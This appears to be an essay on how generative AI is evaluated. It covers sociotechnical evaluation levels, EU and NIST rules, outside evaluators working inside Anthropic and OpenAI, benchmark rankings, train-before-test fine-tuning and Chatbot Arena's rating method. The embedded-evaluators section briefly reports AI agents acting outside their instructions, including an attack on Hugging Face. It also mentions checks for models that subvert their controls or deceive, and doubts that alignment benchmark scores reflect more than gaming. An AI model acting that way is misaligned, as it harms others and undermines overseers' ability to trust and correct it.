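The road-safety case is stronger. As the number of cars and fatal crashes rose, the campaigner Ralph Nader and others pushed for a safety law. Congress passed it in 1966, creating what is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency enforced standards, kept measuring performance such as braking and handling, and by the early 1980s had brought about the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tires. Nader claimed in 1985 that such programs had saved more than 150,000 lives. A 2015 report by the agency estimated that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. Neither source is neutral, and the agency's count starts six years before the law, so testing and enforcement can't account for the whole total, though even a fraction of it would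 be a lot of people.

### Following a false claim from the answer to the public

Weidinger and colleagues use the example of misinformation to show how evaluators can break a vague worry into things they can measure. An evaluator needs only the answer to check whether it is factually correct, but has to run a study with people to find out whether they would believe a false one. Someone has to study the wider system of websites, newsrooms and group chats to find out whether the falsehood spreads.

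The scheme comes from an earlier paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), which calls the three levels capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Whether a reader is misled depends on who is asking, in what setting, and whether the app clearly labels machine-written text. The effect on public knowledge depends on how people in a society share information and whether they have fact-checkers or other authorities to turn to. The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to check each part of a system for faults and judge the whole by the combined results. That doesn't work when people and software interact freely, because interactions between parts can cause accidents.

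A hypothetical example shows what the extra levels add. Out of 1,000 answers, each read by a different person, System A gives 80 with a false claim and System B gives 40, so a benchmark would favour B. But A's answers are worded cautiously and only 20 percent of readers believe the false claims, while B's are worded confidently and 60 percent believe them. A therefore misleads 16 readers and B misleads 24. Now suppose that A's readers are mostly journalists and each misled reader convinces ten other people on average, while each misled reader of B convinces one. The total is then 176 misled people for A and 48 for B. Someone who stopped at the second level would have picked A, even though it misleads more people overall.

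The levels are harder to separate in real cases. The journalists might have believed more of B's claims than other readers did, and then swapping the systems would change all the rates at once. The third level is also by far the hardest to measure, because there is rarely a similar public without the chatbot to compare with. Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the boundaries between levels are gradual and that evaluators can work on all three at the same time. A fix at one level can also do harm at another. For example, a filter for toxic language may remove an unfair share of what some groups write.

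The 2025 paper adds a feedback loop in which problems found in real use lead to new tests. For example, a benchmark may show that a model writes code that runs, but monitoring after release may show that users often misunderstand the code and apply it wrongly. Evaluators can then add a readability test that future models must pass before release. Weidinger and colleagues see early signs of this approach in Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models without exposing private conversations, and in WildBench, a benchmark that the Allen Institute for AI built from real users' requests.

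The loop depends on somebody noticing the problem, which is harder with chatbots than with drugs. A patient with chest pain knows that something is wrong, but a person who has come to believe a false claim doesn't know it is false and so has nothing to report. Records of conversations would help, but the companies hold them.

### Who had looked beyond the output, and what it costs

By December 2023, less than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it, and less than 10 percent considered the wider context. Weidinger and colleagues take these figures from a 2024 survey by Maribeth Rauh and others. The figures are now three years old, and counting evaluations gives a short quiz the same weight as a year-long trial. Still, the gap was so wide that counting somewhat differently would hardly close it.

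Money is part of the reason. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a suite of benchmarks from Stanford. Running it once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, and the open models took 20,000 hours on A100 chips, or more than two years on a single chip. Anthropic and Microsoft waived their fees, so the full price would have been higher. Researchers could run older benchmarks such as SQuAD, a reading test, on a laptop in a few hours.

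Weidinger and colleagues cite these costs to argue that evaluation needs more investment. That seems right, but HELM is an odd example because it is a large collection of static benchmarks, which they consider insufficient. Studies of real users need participants, staff and often months of follow-up as well as computing. HELM's cost is therefore better read as a rough minimum for a serious evaluation program than as an estimate of what their proposal would cost.

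### How far the analogies hold

Before a trial of a blood pressure drug starts, the researchers write down who will take it, for what condition, and what result they will look for, such as the average fall in pressure after 12 weeks. Nobody can write such a protocol for ChatGPT, because the same person may ask it about a tax rule, a rash and a letter of condolence in one afternoon, and there is no single outcome that should improve if it does all of these well.

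Weidinger and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Developers deliberately make these systems open-ended, which makes it hard to decide what to measure and has encouraged vague targets such as "general intelligence". The same request can also produce different answers, and people may form relationships with chatbots that change over months in ways no single conversation would reveal. Instead of one test for every use, they propose that evaluators treat the system as a black box and observe how it behaves in particular settings. Evaluators would begin with the settings where mistakes do the most harm, such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the most vulnerable users. Weidinger and colleagues accept that this means neglecting other uses, and that choosing which uses to test is a value judgement.

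This is a good answer when somebody deploys a model for a specific purpose. A hospital that wants a chatbot to explain blood tests can name the patients, the task and the endpoint (how many people book the repeat test in time), and it could run something close to a drug trial. The answer is weaker for a general chatbot. A patient who pastes a hospital letter into ChatGPT is using it for medicine whether or not anybody tested it for that. Doctors also prescribe drugs for untested conditions, but in that case a trained person makes the decision. Weidinger and colleagues hope that making systems safe in the riskiest settings will make other uses safer too. They give no evidence for this, even though they want other evaluators to check whether results carry over from one setting to another.

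Cars are a better comparison for safety. People drive them anywhere, for any reason, and regulators listed the ways cars hurt people and tested for those instead of trying to list every journey. An evaluator can do the same with a general-purpose model by testing for harms such as dangerous medical advice or help with fraud, whatever the user's original purpose. The list of harms is longer and less settled than it is for cars, but it is much shorter than the list of uses. These tests don't measure how good the model is at useful work.

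Another difficulty, which the paper says less about, is how quickly developers replace models. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, so reports of side effects remain useful. Language models are replaced every few months, and by the time a study of real users is finished, its results may describe a product that nobody sells any more. Medicine has partly solved this problem for flu vaccines. Manufacturers change the strains almost every year, and regulators accept the new version without a full new trial because they know a good deal about what has changed and what hasn't. Nobody yet knows as much about the differences between two versions of a language model, and this may be the best argument for the theories that Weidinger and colleagues ask for.

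The thermometer is the least reassuring of the three examples. Scientists could improve thermometers by comparing them because there was one quantity for them all to measure. Two tests of helpfulness may disagree because one is faulty or because the people who built them want different things from a chatbot.

### Meaning and consequences

Wallach's framework starts from that last problem. The two papers agree that evaluators should say what they are measuring before they measure it, that many of the concepts are contested, and that comparing several measures of the same thing is worthwhile. They differ in emphasis, and the difference shows when money is short.

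Suppose a company can pay for only one study of demeaning text. A follower of Wallach's paper would probably spend the money on deciding which patterns count, since adding a single pattern reversed the ranking in the invented example. A follower of Weidinger's would more likely watch what happens when disabled people use the live system. Neither study is much use alone, since nobody can count demeaning answers without a definition, and a careful definition applied to made-up requests may miss what users encounter.

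The two approaches also tend to reveal different mistakes. In Wallach's framework, a gap in a definition often comes to light when someone reads the definition and objects, which takes little effort and can happen before anyone is hurt. In Weidinger's examples, the gap comes to light when real-world harm persists, as when road deaths kept rising despite better-trained drivers. This is slower, and people are hurt in the meantime, but it can reveal problems that no reader of the definition had thought of. Experiments have tested how well ordinary test scores predict results in use.

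### What the law and public agencies require

The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to evaluate models that pose a systemic risk. Article 51 refers to benchmarks as one way to identify such models, but it names no benchmark and sets no passing score. It presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. An annex adds further criteria, including how many business customers and registered users a model has. The law therefore takes some account of a system's reach into society, as does the third level of Weidinger's scheme.

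Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, to test them by trying to provoke failures, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, much as drug makers report side effects. The European Commission has had powers to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model and its source code, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike drugs, these models do not need approval before release. The rules are closer to those for American car safety, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator can test them and force a recall.

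The EU imposes duties, whereas the United States offers guidance, such as the voluntary draft on automated benchmarks that NIST published in January 2026. The draft covers how to set objectives, choose benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. NIST concedes that such tests cannot meet every objective, but considers them useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money. A companion report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applies a family of statistical models to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. Their method estimates how difficult each question is and often measures the uncertainty of a score more precisely, which helps with reliability but does not improve validity.

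Other NIST projects come closer to what Weidinger and colleagues have in mind. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, sets out four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals and the effects a system has in practice. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes the ARIA pilot, in which human testers try out language models under varied conditions and experts annotate what happened. Bordoloi's *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (2026) reports on another program, which keeps its test data secret so that developers can't train on it. That program has started with models that analyse images.

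Governments have been slower to explain what evaluation results mean. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government evaluators, left the interpretation of results out of its guide to good practice.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 the two largest American developers began to let outside evaluators work on their premises, in response to a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. In one of these, OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, before releasing it, and they depend on the company's monitoring and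 procedures as well as on the model. Apollo sells its services as an evaluator and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. It extends Weidinger's point to the period before a model is on sale, when it can already be in real use.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report on it. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can demand cuts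 in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work to check whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives Apollo's publication terms.

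| Evaluator | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can still tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Also anything learned from staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How the cuts and refusals limit its conclusions |
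| Transluce, at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether cuts affected the conclusions |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September, but the company's program fell short of that. Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

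METR's first reports from Anthropic show how such terms work in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but was able to publish a finding that was awkward for Anthropic: it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of what it was unable to discuss, so readers know which topics are missing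 but have to rely on METR's judgment of the evidence that was removed.

Access also doesn't give evaluators a method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Wiley's chemists could detect a poison in a jar of food, but the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are still developing an equivalent test. The companies can also withhold some of the evidence that other researchers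 would need to check that test.

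## The view that benchmarks only need to rank models

Machine learning made most of its progress without the careful definitions that Wallach and colleagues want or the studies of real use that Weidinger and colleagues want. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, tries to explain how it did so. His explanation, the strongest defence of benchmarks so far, appears in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same title from the institute.

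Hardt accepts almost all of the critics' objections, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and distort the picture of what models can do, and that many results don't carry over to the real world. Benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". In Hardt's view, their main scientific product is the ranking of models, and the scores matter much less. On this view, an image benchmark only has to rank better methods above worse ones often enough that researchers who copy the winner make progress, even if it doesn't capture what seeing is.

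### Where the competitions came from

Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice to DARPA, the American military research agency, which paid for much of the early work on AI. Researchers kept promising it quick results. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. After years of disappointment and budget cuts, DARPA's staff needed a way to tell whether researchers were making progress. In the late 1980s they adopted the common task framework, in which research teams work on the same narrow problem with the same public data, and the organisers score their programs on examples the teams haven't seen.

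The best-known competition of this kind used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points, and much of the field switched to neural networks. Researchers adopted training techniques such as dropout and batch normalisation because these raised ImageNet scores. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015, without researchers having to settle what it means to recognise an object.

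We can't tell from this history how much the benchmark contributed. Computers also became much faster in those years, and we have no comparison case in which researchers evaluated their models some other way.

### What a test score estimates

Statisticians call the underlying technique the holdout method. The builder trains a model on one part of the data and tests it on a part held back. If the test has $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, the empirical error of a model $f$ is its average error on them:

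$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

In the simplest case, $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the empirical error is the share of wrong answers. People want to know the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average of $\ell$ over an endless supply of new examples from the same source.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify treating a model's test score as an estimate of its expected score on the source of the test examples. The model must be independent of the test data, the examples must be independent random draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them. The margin of error on a model's accuracy is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 examples, and about three with 899. A comparison between two models can be more precise, because both answer the same questions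 and a hard question tends to lower both scores. Even so, *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), which introduces a test of 899 questions, warns against drawing conclusions from gaps of less than about two points.

Independence is the condition that researchers break most often. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that a team breaks it as soon as it changes a model in response to a test score. Suppose 100 teams submit pure guesses to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each can expect to score about 50 percent, but the luckiest will probably score about 54. If everyone then copies the winner, the average public score rises by about four points even though the models are no better.

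According to statistical theory, test data should be kept hidden. Researchers instead published it online and tested models on it for years, so the theory can't explain why benchmarks worked.

### The scores fell and the order held

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much damage this had done. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, copying the original procedures as closely as they could, including the image sources and labelling instructions. When they ran existing models on the new pictures, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet loss was equal to about five years of progress, but the ranking of the models hardly changed on either test set.

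| Model | Accuracy on original ImageNet test | Accuracy on new test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because their new images were a little harder. The drop was too large to be chance with 10,000 new images. Overfitting to the old test doesn't explain it well either, because the newest models, which came after the most tuning, tended to lose slightly less than older ones. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. A model's published accuracy therefore depended heavily on how people had filtered the images years earlier.

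On ImageNet, a model's accuracy on the new test set is about 1.11 times its accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points, and this line fits the results well. Any rising line keeps models in order, even if it changes their scores. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, make a similar point with random labels. Suppose two models score 90 and 80 percent on a ten-class test, and random labels then replace the original ones on 30 percent of the images. The scores fall to 66 and 59, although the models are as good as before and the better one still leads.

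Salaudeen and Hardt went much further from the original ImageNet with a new dataset, ImageNot. It also has 1,000 classes, but they are arbitrary and different from ImageNet's, and a program matched the pictures to the labels by their captions with no human check. Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known model designs on it from scratch. The best reached only about 50 percent accuracy, against 85 percent on ImageNet, but all six finished in the same order as on ImageNet, which is impressive for such messy data. However, the designs span a decade of rapid improvement, from AlexNet in 2012 to ConvNeXt in 2022, and the order of closely matched models is harder to preserve.

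More recent comparisons find the same pattern, with limits. They often report Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared how two benchmarks, one general and one biomedical, ranked 13 models that make predictions from tables of data. The tau was 0.77, so the benchmarks agreed on the order of 69 of the 78 pairs. Within single types of task, the tau was only 0.44 to 0.51.

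*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions for language models and got results similar to those Recht and colleagues had found with images. The original scores may overstate the models' ability, but the rankings stayed largely the same. *RehearsalBench* (2026) compared its ranking of 12 language models with their ranking at forecasting the effects of real changes in companies. The two rankings matched closely, with a rank correlation of 0.92 out of a possible 1. However, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and the real changes alone were not quite enough to establish that the models differed at all.

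### Language models prepare for different exams

Entrants in the ImageNet competitions all trained on the same pictures, but developers of language models choose their own training data and rarely disclose it. Andy Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most models have no public figures on how much of the test data they were trained on, and outsiders can't check without the training data.

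A developer can remove every test question from the training data and still train a model on thousands of similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination and don't regard it as cheating, since a developer has good reason to teach a model the kind of task people will give it. But it makes comparisons between models unreliable. In his essay, Hardt compares it to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a better one hasn't.

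To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They compared those trained before and after November 2023, when developers were starting to describe such practices in their reports. With the same amount of computing, the newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model, training it a little further on the same practice material, and both leads shrank to about half a point.

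Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they recreated the gap by giving practice material only to older models, then closed it by training both groups on that material. The second used two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage in this format, but they pulled ahead once the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Because the questions were the same in both versions, the newer models probably pulled ahead because they were better at multiple choice, rather than because they had memorised the answers.

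### Giving every model the same preparation

Hardt's group then proposed fine-tuning as a standard step before any comparison. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings before and after.

| Rankings compared (average Kendall's tau) | Models tested as they are | After the same fine-tuning |
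|---|---|---|
| All pairs of the 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open, a question-answering test, with the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Tests of language understanding with each other | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| The two mathematics tests with each other | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Two benchmarks agreed on about 76 percent of pairs of models before the fine-tuning and 88 percent after it, ignoring ties. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the scores came close to varying along a single dimension. Even two tests of the same skill often disagreed, as the low figure for mathematics in the middle column shows, so choosing a benchmark close to one's own needs may not avoid the problem.

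Fine-tuning could have produced the agreement artificially by making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this. Before any fine-tuning, they ranked the base models by how well each predicted ordinary text, and this ranking already matched the later benchmark rankings fairly well, with a tau of 0.78. The match was weaker for models trained to follow instructions, which are closer to what people use, with a tau of only 0.51.

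The experiment has other limits. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning went wrong, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, and this may make the method look better than it is. All the models date from before 2025 and have at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller and weaker than today's leading systems. Some companies don't let outsiders easily fine-tune their models, and many newer benchmarks come without practice material.

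The choice of practice material also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on different sets of reasoning examples, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. In their alternative, the model learns from only one example with a known answer, then practises on the test questions themselves without seeing the answers. It tries each question several times, and the training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer. This method also made model rankings on two mathematics tests agree more closely. It nearly eliminated the average 27-point lead that specially trained mathematics models had over the model they came from, though models that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept an advantage. Models did about equally well on a half of the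 test that was kept out of the practice, which suggests that they were not just learning the particular questions they practised on.

The remedy restores much of the agreement, but the new ranking measures something different. Zhang (2026) explains in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that ordinary leaderboards show which model works best immediately, while the fine-tuned ranking shows which tends to adapt best to new data. A company that plans to train a model on its own documents needs the second kind of ranking, but someone asking a chatbot about a blood test needs the first, and for that person a model already trained for the test may be the better choice. When two sound procedures rank the same models differently, we have to decide what we want the ranking to measure. This is part of what Hardt's defence was meant to avoid, and it is the kind of question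 Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to answer before they start.

### How far an order can carry a conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish between the conclusions people draw from a benchmark, which helps to show where the defence holds. Generalization is the step from the test examples to new examples of the same kind, and it depends on the three conditions of the holdout method. Extrapolation is the step to other benchmarks, and it requires results that still hold when the data or scoring rule changes. Conceptualization is the step to the task people have in mind, such as image classification in general, and it requires a test that captures what the task involves.

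Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to ImageNet. Accuracy scores support generalization fairly well despite years of reuse, but not extrapolation, since small changes to the pictures lower models' scores by many points. The order of the models does support extrapolation, because models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other collections. They therefore consider the claim about order the best supported. It is a more modest claim, and it can hold even when something raises or lowers all the models' scores together.

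It is less certain that the ranking holds for image classification in general. About 20 percent of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, but each picture has only one official answer. The competition made up for this by allowing five guesses, so a program gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer if one guess is right, even if the other four have nothing to do with the picture. When experts listed all the plausible labels, the gaps between models shrank.

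For language models, a tau of 0.52 between benchmarks means that a ranking on one test is a poor guide to the ranking on another, unless somebody fine-tunes the models first. Hardt accepts that the stable rankings of the ImageNet years don't extend to today's collections of many tests, where adding a weak model can change which model comes first.

### Whether the best model is good enough

A hospital is choosing among three chatbots that misstate a result in 9, 6 and 4 of every 100 letters. It should probably buy none of them. If the figures were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the ranking would be the same, but the hospital might buy the best one. Regulators also need more than a ranking. The EU's AI Act has rules for models with high-impact capabilities, and a model that ranks tenth at planning cyberattacks may still be able to carry one out.

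Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a real competition in which even the best models predicted poorly. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict life outcomes for 15-year-olds, using data from more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a parent's layoff. A welfare office that chose the top model would still have had little idea which families would struggle. The ranking was also unstable, since the top model for grades changed more than half the time when the organisers resampled the test data.

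Defenders of rankings could add humans to the list. If a chatbot ranked above the doctors who now write the letters, that would be some evidence that it is good enough, but only if the doctors' place is as stable as the models' places. There is little reason to expect that. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, all the models lost points together, but a person who knows what a dog looks like might have lost hardly any. Hardt's essay also lists comparisons between humans and machines among the things that benchmarks distort most.

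Another possible reply is to convert scores from one setting to another. On the line for ImageNet, a score of about 81 percent on the old test corresponds to 70 percent on the new one. But Recht and colleagues found that line only by collecting 10,000 new pictures and testing the models on them, and the line for CIFAR-10 was much steeper. A hospital would have to test several chatbots on its own patients' letters to find the equivalent line, and those tests would already give it the chatbots' error rates.

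Salaudeen and Hardt emphasize rankings but say that accuracy on a well-made test still matters. Their argument is about how a research field finds better methods, and a ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two designs. The hospital can also use a ranking to decide which chatbots to try first.

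## The view that users should judge by voting

The benchmarks that Hardt defends rank models by checking their answers against a key. Arena, a public website, ranks them by having visitors read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Constantin (2026) writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses Arena's leaderboard.

LMSYS, a research group with members at several universities, launched the site as Chatbot Arena in the spring of 2023. Chatbot Arena moved to its own website in September 2024, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gives greater independence as one reason. In 2025 the Berkeley researchers who ran the site formed a company and renamed it LMArena (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). The company shortened the name to Arena in January 2026.

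### Why ask the person who made the request

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, raise three objections to the usual tests, which have fixed questions and known answers. The questions aren't open-ended, so the tests miss much of what people do with chatbots. The questions also stay the same, so they can leak into training data. And for many complex tasks, nobody can establish a right answer.

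Their solution is to take fresh requests from anyone who visits the site and let them judge the replies. A model can't have memorised a request that somebody has just made up, though it may have trained on thousands like it. Nobody has to write an answer key either. Someone who wants help with a letter of condolence knows the family and can tell which draft to send, while an outside marker rarely knows as much. Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" on a conference slide.

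Users compare answers instead of scoring them because people use scores differently. One person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9, yet both can say which of two answers they prefer. Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing the choice.

By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes. Their requests were varied. When software sorted them into 600 topics, the largest topic made up only 1 percent. But Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, who may not represent users in general. The votes also covered only helpfulness, not safety.

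To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students fact-check and rejudge a random sample of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. Voters agreed with the students 73 to 83 percent of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. These rates support the votes less than they seem to, because voters and students both mostly chose GPT-4-Turbo and so would often agree by chance. Against Llama-2-13B, voters chose it 81 percent of the time and one student 89 percent. Ignoring ties, two people who picked it that often at random would agree about 75 percent of the time, and the voters and this student agreed 73 percent of the time. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, agreement was better than chance by about 7 percentage points for one student and 12 for the other. A single vote is therefore a noisy signal, and Arena depends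 on collecting a great many.

### From a request to a published rating

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors vote on Arena. The visitor types a request, and Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote.

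Chiang and colleagues describe a design in which Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, because an extra vote is most useful where the result is least certain. With random pairing, they needed 54 percent more votes to estimate the models' win rates against each other equally well. The calculation gives less weight to each vote on a pair that Arena shows often, so that all pairs count equally. Software also filters out conversations that mention the name of a model or its maker.

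Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Every language model gets one rating. If $a$ and $b$ are the ratings of models A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(a-b)/400}}$$

If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, and $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, so A should get 1/1.56 of the votes, or 64 percent. A lead of 10 points gives 51 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. The scale resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Arena used Elo at first but switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates.

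Software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. If A gets 64 percent of the votes against B, and B gets 64 percent against C, then A is rated 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, so A should get 76 percent against C. But A might get only 60 percent, perhaps because C is good at the things A is bad at. No three ratings can then reproduce all three results, so the software gives the closest fit. Statisticians can still calculate a margin of error for these ratings, but the ratings will predict some pairings badly.

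Since November 2025, Arena has given each model its own rank and a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow. A model ranked third with a spread of 1 to 6 could be anywhere from best to sixth best.

### What the rating leaves out

The formula uses only the gap between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change none of the predictions. A rating on its own therefore doesn't show how good a model is. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes the score as "not a percentage of anything".

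Suppose two chatbots explain the HbA1c result of 49 from the earlier example. One warmly tells the patient that the result is normal, and the other bluntly says that the patient has diabetes. Both are wrong, because the result is over the threshold but one test can't confirm the diagnosis. If 64 of 100 users prefer the warm answer, that chatbot leads by 100 points, the same lead it would have if both answers were true. Users can press "both are bad", but the rating model uses only the difference between the two ratings, so it can't lower both at once and at most counts the vote as a tie. As with Hardt's rankings, a hospital can't tell from the ratings whether even the best chatbot is good enough.

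One overall rating also hides how much the gap between two models varies by kind of request. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 requests from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge in place of voters. GPT-4 won 97 percent of the time on programming games in Python but only 53 percent on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to leads of nearly 600 points and about 20 points on the rating scale. The overall gap therefore depends on what visitors ask about.

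### Taking style out of the votes

A long, neatly formatted answer may win votes whatever it says. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features of each answer to the calculation: its length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. The formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(a-b+s)/400}}, \qquad s = \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \beta_3 d_3 + \beta_4 d_4$$

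Each $d$ measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and each $\beta$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The software estimates these effects and the ratings together. It can separate them because the differences between the two models' answers vary from request to request. For example, A's answer is longer on some requests and B's on others, and comparing the votes in these cases shows how much length matters. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding such features as one reason for using Bradley–Terry.

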